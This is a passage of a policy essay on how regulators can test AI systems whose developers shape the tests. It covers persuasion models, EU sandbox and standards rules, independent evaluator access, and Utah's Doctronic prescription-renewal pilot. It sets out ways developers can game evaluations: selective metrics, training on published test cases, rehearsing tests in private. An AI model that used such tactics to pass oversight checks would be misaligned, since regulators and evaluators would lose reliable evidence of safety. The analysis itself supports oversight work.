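The developer's model remained well short of the best one when the test was published, no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. With a random private test, a developer that knew about most of the skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best model. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the shortfall kept growing, and faster when each round revealed more tasks. With corrections, it rose at first and then fell. Revealing many tasks while updating the test slowly was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues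 say many benchmarks work this way by default.

The simulated developer always maximises its expected score, so these results are better evidence that the theory is consistent than of how companies behave. Updating a test is also slow. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Private tests are harder for outsiders to audit, and a company that fails on secret cases will want to know whether they were fair. A regulator might therefore publish cases once it has stopped using them.

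### Mandating part of the design

A regulator that can't write a good test can still set the parts of the design it understands. It can require pre-registration without knowing anything about how the system fails. It has to know which harms it cares about to choose the metric, and most regulators do. It needs some idea of which patients are hard cases to choose the population, and hospitals may be able to tell it.

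The developer will use any freedom the regulator leaves it in designing the test. Suppose the regulator requires 200 hard cases but lets the developer set the pass mark and report only a pass or a fail. In the earlier example, a safe service makes a serious error in 0.2% of hard cases and an unsafe one in 2%. The developer will allow one error. About 94% of safe services and 9% of unsafe ones then pass, the probability that a service that passes is safe is 0.82, and the regulator gains 0.09.

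If the regulator also required the developer to report the number of errors, it would approve only error-free services, because a service with exactly one error has a posterior of 0.62. The regulator's gain would rise to 0.16. This rule requires no technical knowledge, so full reporting is probably the first thing to mandate.

### Agreeing the test together

The two sides can also combine what they know by negotiating the design. The FDA does this for some important drug trials through a special protocol assessment. The company submits its plan before the trial starts, and the agency comments on the design, including the number of patients and the main outcome. A written agreement doesn't guarantee approval, but the agency normally can't demand a different design later unless a serious scientific problem emerges after the trial begins.

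The regulator's gain from such a negotiation depends on what happens if talks fail. If the only alternative is no pilot, the regulator's fallback is worth nothing, and a developer that bargains hard can insist on its favourite pilot. Suppose instead that the developer must take a crude official test if talks fail, and that 95% of safe services and 10% of unsafe ones pass it. That test is worth 0.075 to the regulator and gives the developer a 35.5% chance of approval. The developer could offer a test that every safe service passes and that meets a bar of 0.8. This is also worth 0.075 to the regulator, but it raises the chance of approval to 37.5%. So even if nobody ever takes the official test, it lets the regulator hold out for a pilot worth at least 0.075.

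In the EU, this kind of negotiation happens mainly in sandboxes. Under the AI Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, the agreed sandbox plan must describe the methodology. For tests in real-world conditions, the authority must also specifically agree to the terms and safeguards.

*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) describes software that would help developers and regulators configure tests with a technical expert. The expert uses a description of the system to select tests and datasets from a shared catalogue, and the regulator helps plan the tests. Everyone sees the results on the same dashboard, and tamper-proof logs record every test and change. Developers must also hand over the results of any tests they ran before entering the sandbox.

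The logs would make it much harder for a developer to try five metrics and report only one, at least inside the sandbox. But Landa-Oregi and colleagues note that authorities in some countries have "limited to no technical expertise" in assessing AI, so the expert may have more say over the test than the regulator. The researchers also allow the developer and the expert to be the same organisation in some cases, in which case the developer would again choose its own test. So far they have shown the software at conferences and a workshop, and have left a proper evaluation for later.

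Developers may also look for the regulator that is easiest to negotiate with. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that they could shop around if national sandboxes take different approaches. Article 58 makes shopping around more attractive because taking part in one country's sandbox has the same legal effect throughout the EU. Under the final sandbox regulation, whose preamble appears in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), authorities are to use common criteria and templates and depart from them only where strictly necessary. Common templates should help, but two authorities can fill in the same one and still agree to tests of very different difficulty.

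### What EU law says about test design

The AI Act mostly leaves the design of tests to developers. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, developers must test high-risk systems before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This resembles pre-registration, but the article doesn't name the metrics or set the thresholds. The developer's best visible pilot, which one in seven unsafe services pass, also uses a metric and a threshold set in advance.

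Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the most capable general-purpose models to be evaluated with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't prescribe particular benchmarks or pass marks. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) find the same is true in the US of the FDA's guidance on AI and the risk framework from NIST, the national standards institute. They suggest that regulators avoid detailed rules because they would quickly become obsolete.

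The EU expects technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. Following these standards is voluntary, but authorities presume that a system that conforms to them meets the matching legal requirements. If a standard includes a test, the test may therefore work much like a mandate, and a crude test could do harm. In the triage example, a regulator that had to accept every pass on a test with a false pass rate of 20% would lose 0.135 per application and would be better off with no test.

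Most of the standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't bring the same presumption. Partly because of the delays, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

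A developer that helps draft a standard can also influence every test based on it, long before any regulator sees a pilot. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how EU AI standards are drafted.

The European Commission's 2025 draft of the sandbox rules would have had authorities publish sandbox benchmarks and testing tools that had proved relevant to compliance. This would help small companies, but publishing the actual test cases would let developers train on them. Authorities could publish the method and a few example cases and keep the rest private.

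### When a mandate is worth it

The regulator should first consider mandating its own test in areas where it already understands how systems fail. A health regulator could probably assemble a decent set of hard triage cases from hospital records, but it would find it much harder to write a test for a new kind of AI agent.

A mandate is also more attractive if the regulator can't rely on a bar, for example because it can't see what developers' tests contain or because everyone expects it to relent. A city that will rule on only one robotaxi company has this problem. Writing a test for a single applicant would be expensive, but the city could adopt a larger regulator's test and add local conditions such as snow.

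An official test needs enough applicants to justify its upkeep, because the regulator has to keep replacing test cases as they leak. If that work costs the equivalent of 2 units a year, and the test is worth 0.18 more per application than letting developers choose, the benefit exceeds the cost at 12 or more applications a year. If the test is too expensive to take, developers will give up on some safe services, as in Henry and Ottaviani's model of costly research. Developers who run the official test on their own premises can also rehearse it in private, so a mandate works best when the regulator or an outside evaluator runs the test.

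## When the regulator needs independent access

A regulator that wants to run a test itself needs independent access, meaning that it or an evaluator it trusts can test the system without the developer choosing the test. This access takes time and money, but having the option can improve the developer's pilot even if the regulator never uses it.

### An inspection that never happens

Suppose that after the pilot, the triage regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals for certain whether the service is safe. The inspection costs c, in the same units as the gain of 1 from a safe approval. At a posterior of p, the regulator's options are worth

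refusing: 0

approving without an inspection: 4p − 3

inspecting, then approving only if the service is safe: p − c

An inspection avoids a loss of 3 if the service is unsafe, so its expected benefit over immediate approval is 3 × (1 − p). The regulator approves without inspecting only if this benefit is at most c, which means p must be at least 1 − c/3.

If c is 0.3, the posterior has to reach 0.9 for the regulator to approve without inspecting. The developer could run a weaker pilot and let the regulator inspect, but then only the safe services, 30% of the total, would get approval. The developer prefers a pilot designed to reach exactly 0.9, because a third of services would then get approval. The regulator approves every service that passes, never inspects, and gains 0.2.

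| Cost of an inspection | Posterior needed to avoid one | Chance of approval | Regulator's gain | Gain from inspection alone, with no pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 31% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 33% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 36% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

If an inspection costs 0.75 or more, the option to inspect is worthless. The regulator would never use it, so the developer goes back to the pilot that wins approval 40% of the time.

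The developer runs the same pilot here as it would under an announced bar of 0.9, but the regulator doesn't have to keep a promise. At a posterior of 0.8, where it would be tempted to relent on a bar, an inspection that costs 0.3 is worth 0.5 to it, compared with 0.2 for approving straight away. The regulator will therefore want to carry out its threat to inspect, and the developer knows this. So the option to inspect could work even for a regulator with no reputation to protect.

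The threat of inspection works only if the regulator can get access. If it needs the developer's permission, or a year to hire staff, the cost of an inspection may be above 0.75. The developer also has a reason to make access difficult. Raising the regulator's cost from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the chance of approval from 33% to 36% and cut the regulator's gain from 0.20 to 0.12. The regulator should therefore settle the terms of access before the pilot starts.

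### Does cheaper access always help?

In the table, cheaper inspections are always better for the regulator. Matyskova and Montes (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition*, study a receiver who can gather her own information after seeing the sender's. They find that the sender provides enough information that she gathers none herself, and that the sender has less power to persuade her when information is cheaper for her to gather. An earlier version, Matysková and Montes (2021), *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, explains why she gathers none. Testing costs the sender nothing in the model, so the sender can add to its own test whatever the receiver would have gone on to discover. Her decisions stay the same, and she has no reason to look further.

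With two states and two actions, they prove that cheaper information never hurts the receiver, provided the sender benefits from persuasion. This result covers a regulator that can only approve or refuse, but not one with more options. In one of their examples, the receiver can respond mildly or strongly to news in either direction. She responds strongly once she is sure enough of the facts, but the sender always prefers a mild response. A developer would be in a similar position if it could accept extra checks but feared a recall.

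The sender in this example keeps the receiver just uncertain enough to respond mildly. If the receiver can't investigate at all, she ends up 87.5% sure of the truth. As investigating gets easier, a receiver who is that sure would investigate and then respond strongly, so the sender tells her less. Her certainty falls to about 79%, and she is worse off even though she never investigates. Once investigating is easy enough, the sender can no longer prevent a strong response and reveals everything.

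Cheap access can also backfire when the regulator has only two options, if the inspection is crude. Matysková and Montes assume that the receiver can buy any kind and amount of information, but an inspection is often a fixed package. Suppose the triage regulator can buy a check that passes 90% of safe services and 10% of unsafe ones.

If the check costs 0.2, the regulator approves without it once the posterior probability that the service is safe reaches 0.89. The developer designs the pilot so that a pass produces that posterior, and the regulator gains 0.19. If the check costs 0.1, the regulator is willing to buy it at a posterior as low as one third. The developer now does best with a very weak pilot that passes every safe service and six in seven unsafe ones. A pass is just enough to make the check worth buying, and errors in the check then get some unsafe services approved. The developer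 is approved 33% of the time, compared with 32% if it ran a pilot strong enough to win approval without the check. The regulator gains nothing, so halving the cost of the check leaves it 0.19 worse off.

Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, find a similar problem when a certifier can't commit to how much it will investigate. Applicants may disclose less, and the certifier may prefer to commit to a test that is more expensive or less accurate. The working version, by Bizzotto, Rudiger and Vigier (2019), adds that simple testing rules can help. The triage regulator could announce that it will refuse, without a check, any service whose pilot leaves the posterior below 0.75. With the check at 0.1, the developer would then aim for a posterior of 0.93 and the regulator would gain 0.23. But at a posterior of 0.6 the check would be worth 0.32, so the regulator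 would be tempted to break its rule. The triage regulator doesn't need to commit if its inspection is thorough, but it may need to if the inspection is crude.

All these examples assume that pilots are free. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025), the sender pays for the information it provides, and each of many receivers has a different private cost of finding out the truth. The receivers could be hospitals deciding whether to adopt the triage service. If the hospitals will check for themselves anyway, the developer may prefer not to pay for a pilot.

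In one case of the model, a service has a prior probability of 0.3 of being safe, hospitals adopt at a posterior of about 0.5, and the pilot is fairly expensive. If the average cost of a check then falls from 0.33 to 0.25 (where a wrong decision costs about 1), the developer can be led to drop the pilot. The chance that a hospital checks rises from 45% to 60%, but the chance that it confirms a safe service falls from 22.5% to 18%, because it no longer has pilot results to help it choose which services to check. The hospitals are worse off on average, and so is the developer. A regulator that gets cheaper access should therefore keep requiring a proper pilot.

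Lukyanov and Safaryan also consider what happens when receivers share their findings. Each receiver checks less often because it hopes to learn from another. For a given pilot, sharing still makes receivers better off on average, even when they end up less well informed. This is a decent argument for regulators in different countries to share their inspection results.

### When the regulator can't see the pilot

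The threat of an inspection leads a developer to run a better pilot only if the regulator can tell that it is better. If the regulator can't see the pilot's mix of cases, a clean record is no evidence of safety, and it has to rely on actual inspections. If each inspection costs 0.1, the regulator would inspect every service and gain 0.2. If it could see the mix, it would gain 0.27 without inspecting any. When the mix is hidden and each inspection costs 0.3, the regulator gains nothing.

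Often the regulator can start by reading the developer's records, which is much cheaper than a full inspection. For example, when the developer picked the best of five metrics, seeing all five results was worth 0.28 to the regulator. If the developer had registered a single metric in advance, the records would add nothing. Access to records is therefore most valuable when the developer has not registered a plan or could have rehearsed the test in private.

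Hidden testing doesn't always benefit the developer. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models an agent that tests a product in stages and chooses whether to disclose its findings to a decision-maker who may withdraw the product. The agent gains from secrecy only if the decision-maker is already inclined enough to keep the product. The triage regulator, with its prior of 0.3, is not inclined to approve. But in her model both sides would want to withdraw a product they knew to be unsafe, while the triage developer wants approval whether or not the product is safe. Her result is therefore more reassuring about developers that have a lot to lose from accidents.

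Access can also reveal faults that nobody tested for. A log contains only the results of tests the developer thought to run, so a regulator worried about unknown faults needs to try the system directly.

### What evaluators need

Few regulators have the staff to test advanced AI models, so outside evaluators do much of this work. Most are small non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter setting out what evaluators need when they work inside an AI company. More than 200 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

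Under the letter's proposal, companies would give evaluators the same access as their highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This access covers the systems, data and tools that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, and private conversations with the relevant staff. An evaluator could then test a model with and without its safeguards and check that the tested version is the one the company will release, both of which are hard to do through the public interface alone.

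Evaluators also need freedom to choose their methods and publish what they find. Under the Forum's conditions, they keep full editorial control, and a company may ask only for temporary redactions that protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security. SecureBio, which follows the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance. Without rules like these, a company could recreate the best-of-five problem by inviting five evaluators and letting only the most favourable one publish.

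In its letter, the Forum rules out payments that depend on the findings, and evaluators that AI companies own or govern or that do other significant business with them. It asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. It also wants companies to bring in several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree, which would help a regulator judge how much a result depends on who ran the test.

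The letter doesn't specify how long evaluators should get. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to ensure that qualified independent evaluators have adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), though "adequate" leaves a lot of room for argument. The EU's AI Office has also held a workshop on what should count as qualified and independent, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

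### Commitments in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month.

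The accord gives a regulator much less than the inspection in the example would. The company hires the auditor, and an audit of safety practices need not include a new test of the system. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) said in October that nobody had settled how to fund evaluators, how much access to give them or whom they should report to.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, uses the same phrase in its report on third-party assessments. A developer that decides when testing is appropriate can leave out the cases where it expects a bad result.

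EU law comes closer to giving the regulator a real option to inspect. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, through the public interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools". In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, commented on draft rules that define these means. The draft includes access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company gives its employees. The Institute welcomes this because tests through the interface miss some risks, and because clear rules make long legal battles less likely. In the example, deeper access and clearer rules would both make the threat of an inspection more credible.

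California is building a supply of evaluators. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

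Some companies have already given evaluators access. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) audited Google DeepMind through a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that gives evaluators deep access without requiring the company to hand everything over. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told CNBC that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak and Balesni said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties.

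OpenAI disputed this, saying that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says in the same article that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He also says that talking to METR was his job.

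The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company needs to control who shares its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while talking to an evaluator. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, if the remaining staff become less willing to talk, evaluators will find it harder to learn which tests to run. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, agreed before the evaluation starts, would protect both the company and its employees.

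### What access costs

The most obvious drawback is the security risk. Every outsider with access to a model's weights creates another way for somebody to steal them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to work out how companies could manage this risk. Google supported the project. An enclave like the one AVERI used reduces the risk but takes work to set up. On AVERI's site, Carly Tryens argues that rules requiring secure access include little guidance on how to achieve it.

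Evaluators also have confidential information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that research on access has mostly dealt with companies' security and often overlooked evaluators'. If an evaluator runs its private test cases on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them and train on them. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private for this reason.

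Delay matters because AI products change quickly. Suppose a new version will replace the triage service after a year, and an inspection takes three months. Waiting for the inspection would lose a quarter of a safe service's benefit. Even if delay were the inspection's only drawback, the regulator would approve without one when its posterior probability that the service is safe was at least 0.92, and its gain would fall from 0.30 to about 0.23. Access that is already in place when the pilot starts would avoid most of this loss.

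The hardest problem to control is evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators' contracts with those companies can create a conflict of interest. Even when their pay doesn't depend on what they find, evaluators may want to be invited back.

In the example, suppose an inspection costs 0.3, but the evaluator doesn't report half of the unsafe services it finds. A regulator that knows this expects an inspection to prevent only half as much harm, so it deters the developer no better than if the evaluator were honest and an inspection cost 0.6. The developer then aims for a posterior of 0.8 instead of 0.9, and the regulator's gain falls from 0.2 to 0.075. A regulator that wrongly trusted the evaluator would do worse whenever it relied on an inspection.

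Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps here. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff also work for the company, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. Medical journals, by contrast, commonly ask about the past few years. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which the answer on simultaneous employment was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. He also notes that Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, took investment from Anthropic in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose a stake that a competitor still held, but would not forbid the arrangement. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding, and extending the checklist would be easy.

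Stopping a company from rewarding evaluators with future access is harder. Leicht notes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote the findings they like through how they grant access. He also describes an opposing incentive for evaluators, who get more attention for alarming results. A regulator therefore can't assume that every evaluator is too lenient.

AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, and took no payment for the DeepMind audit. But philanthropy can't easily pay for every evaluation, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that much of the charitable money in this field has close ties to the industry. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the companies pay into a common fund, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum. This would make it harder for any one company to punish an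 evaluator, but the companies together would still control the money. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every applicant and choose the evaluator itself. Evaluators who wanted more work would then have to satisfy the regulator rather than the developer.

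## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, Doctronic wrote most of the test of its own AI for renewing prescriptions, and the state has since changed parts of that test. The company, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, approached the state with the idea, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can try out an AI product, if the agency regulating the field agrees. The Office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the service started that winter.

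### The first evidence

Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company reviewed these cases itself, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* notes, and both of its founders co-wrote the study. The results convinced the founders that their system could handle renewals and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

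The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's much less often, in 81% of cases. The diagnoses therefore differed in 95 cases and the plans in only four, so at least 91 of the 95 cases with different diagnoses had plans that counted as matching. This may be harmless, since many minor infections call for the same rest and fluids. But it also means that the AI could misjudge what was wrong with a patient and still score a match. (A mismatch wasn't always the AI's mistake, either. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged Doctronic's performance superior in 36.1% of them.)

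Unlike diagnosing a new complaint in urgent care, renewing a prescription requires judging whether a drug the patient already takes is still suitable. This may depend on a change in kidney function or blood pressure since the last appointment. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote that a patient's records over time are most informative in chronic care, which is what the pilot covers.

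An AI that never asked about kidney disease could still do very well on sore throats. The 99.2% result is therefore almost as likely if the AI has a fault like that as if it doesn't, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The study is better evidence against cruder faults, such as inventing facts, because it found no hallucinations in the 500 cases.

### Who proposed what

The state published its contract with Doctronic as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), with the company's proposal attached as a binding schedule. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of prescription records, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It can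 then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

Under the signed terms, a physician would check the first 250 patients' renewals before the renewals went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would check the renewals after they had gone to a pharmacy. Physicians would then check 5–10% of all renewals each month.

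| Feature | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Prescription renewals as the use to test | Doctronic |
| List of 192 eligible drugs | Doctronic, after Utah clinicians had several drugs removed |
| No injectable drugs | Doctronic |
| No controlled substances, new prescriptions or changes of dose | Doctronic's proposal |
| Checks on 250 patients, then 1,000, then a sample | Doctronic's proposal |
| What to measure in each phase | Doctronic's proposal |
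| Monthly reports covering complaints, harm and a random sample of cases | The state's part of the agreement |
| 250 renewals in each drug group, not 250 in total | A later amendment |

The table probably understates the state's role. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical reviewers suggested many changes before the launch and that many of these went into the pilot. Parts of Doctronic's signed proposal may therefore have come from those reviewers.

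The proposal lists measures for the first phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. However, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies may propose benchmarks, but the Office and the licensing agency have to approve them, and Doctronic can't enter the second phase without the Office's approval.

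The amendment on drug groups is a clear improvement. The drug list has nine classes, so 250 patients would have averaged about 28 per class, and renewing heartburn tablets without errors is weak evidence that the system can renew blood thinners safely. If the groups are the same as these classes, Doctronic now needs 2,250 renewals before all of its drugs can leave the first phase.

### Five months of results

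Utah published the pilot's first results in May 2026. The AI either recommended a renewal or escalated the case to a physician, and a physician then judged whether the AI's decision was right.

| AI's decision | Share of requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% | 9% (wanted more information) |
| Escalate | 28% | 69% | 31% (thought it overly cautious) |

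Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of requests. The 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 96% if there were 100 requests, and about 86% to 94% if there were 250.

When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. The second review could only raise the first physician's approval rate of 91%, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second physician approved about two thirds of those cases, or 6% of all recommended renewals. If the two physicians were interchangeable and the second had reviewed every case, the second would also have questioned some renewals that the first had approved, amounting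 to about 6% of all recommended renewals, and both would have approved about 85%.

By the same arithmetic, two physicians would agree with each other about 88% of the time. That fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, which reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a decent result for the AI, but it doesn't show that the physicians were right.

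Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it was overly cautious. Patients might well benefit, but the 91% figure applies to the AI before any such change. If the AI stopped escalating those cases, it would renew about 81% of requests instead of 72%, and the regulator would need new data on the additional renewals. The Office said it was in no rush for the AI to become less cautious. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor and member of the state's advisory group, has warned that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny.

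### What the reviewers could see

The physicians who reviewed the AI's decisions worked for Doctronic, so they may have given the company's product the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. Physicians whose names go on prescriptions also have their own reasons to be careful, but the state can't tell from an agreement rate how often they favored the AI. Outside physicians could check by judging a random sample of the same cases without seeing the earlier verdicts.

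The reviewers also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, a problem that using outside physicians wouldn't solve. Suppose a patient taking a blood pressure drug has recently developed kidney disease, but the AI doesn't ask about it and the patient doesn't mention it. The physician reads an unremarkable history and agrees with the renewal, so the error goes into the data as a success.

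In the 9% of cases where reviewers disagreed with the AI, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. But they can't know how a patient would have answered a question that neither they nor the AI thought to ask. They are about as likely to agree with the AI when it has missed such a question as when it hasn't, however many cases they review. A clinician could interview a random sample of patients from scratch, or read their full medical records, and then compare his or her decisions with the AI's.

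### What 250 clean cases can show

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page of updates on the pilot. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and physicians as higher than "minor-to-moderate risk".

Suppose a drug group gets through its 250 renewals without a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is r and errors are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − r)²⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when

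r = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

At 95% confidence, the pilot's record can't rule out a serious error rate as high as about 1.2%, or 120 serious errors per 10,000 renewals. The true rate could be far lower, even zero. To bring this upper limit down to 0.1%, the pilot would need about 3,000 renewals with no serious errors.

| Renewals reviewed, with no serious errors | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
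|---|---|
| 28 | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 350 | 0.9% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that reviewers catch every serious error. If they caught only half, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 2.4% after 250 cases in which reviewers found none. The error rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, as with the triage service.

The second phase would help if physicians reviewed renewals for all 1,000 additional patients, as the agreement requires. According to Fierce Healthcare, however, the company checks only 10% of cases in this phase. If so, the two phases would total 350 reviews instead of 1,250, assuming one renewal per patient.

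### The Medical Licensing Board objects

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Board advises the state on licensing doctors, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service had launched, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the state medical board. They also argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

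The state refused the next day. Physicians were still reviewing every decision, so the state believed the pilot already met the normal standard of care. The Utah Department of Commerce cited the medical review before launch and its power to change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also invited the Board to help assess the data, particularly the agreement and escalation rates.

This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, at least if the physicians' checks were thorough, but it is less convincing for later phases, when prescriptions will go to pharmacies before a physician sees them. The agreement rates that the state offered to share can't show whether the AI asks the right questions, which was close to the Board's main concern. The Board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office to discuss proposals.

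### Should renewals require health records?

The May memorandum deals directly with what the AI may not know. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, while a full health record may also contain laboratory results, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. The Office considered three options:

- Require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record, or hold a free telehealth visit, before the AI can renew anything.
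- Require Doctronic to recommend one of these, but let patients decline and record their reasons.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

It recommended the second. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the service might help most. The Office also argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records, though it accepted that a pharmacist who knows the patient has information a chatbot lacks.

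The memorandum's case against a strict rule rests partly on the claim that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also calls for current laboratory values before renewals of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. Missing records could therefore still matter quite a lot for some drugs on the list.

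The recommended option could also produce better evidence. For patients who agree to share their records, a physician could judge the renewal once from the AI's notes and again with the full record. Comparing the two judgments would show how often the AI had missed something important, at least for those patients. People who decline may be sicker or see doctors less often, and according to the memorandum, nobody yet knows how the pilot's users select themselves.

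The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and adding questions about bleeding before any blood thinner renewal. Flecainide has since come off the list, along with butalbital, a headache medicine. The Office also wanted Doctronic to delete the statement in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Such a waiver could give Doctronic less reason to run a demanding test.

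### Pass marks and outside evaluators

Utah's next agreement on renewals, with Legion Health, set pass marks in advance. Legion's AI renews psychiatric drugs, and according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and its 97% after the second review would both have missed the first mark. The comparison is rough, because Legion covers a narrower set of drugs and the two companies may not count disagreement the same way.

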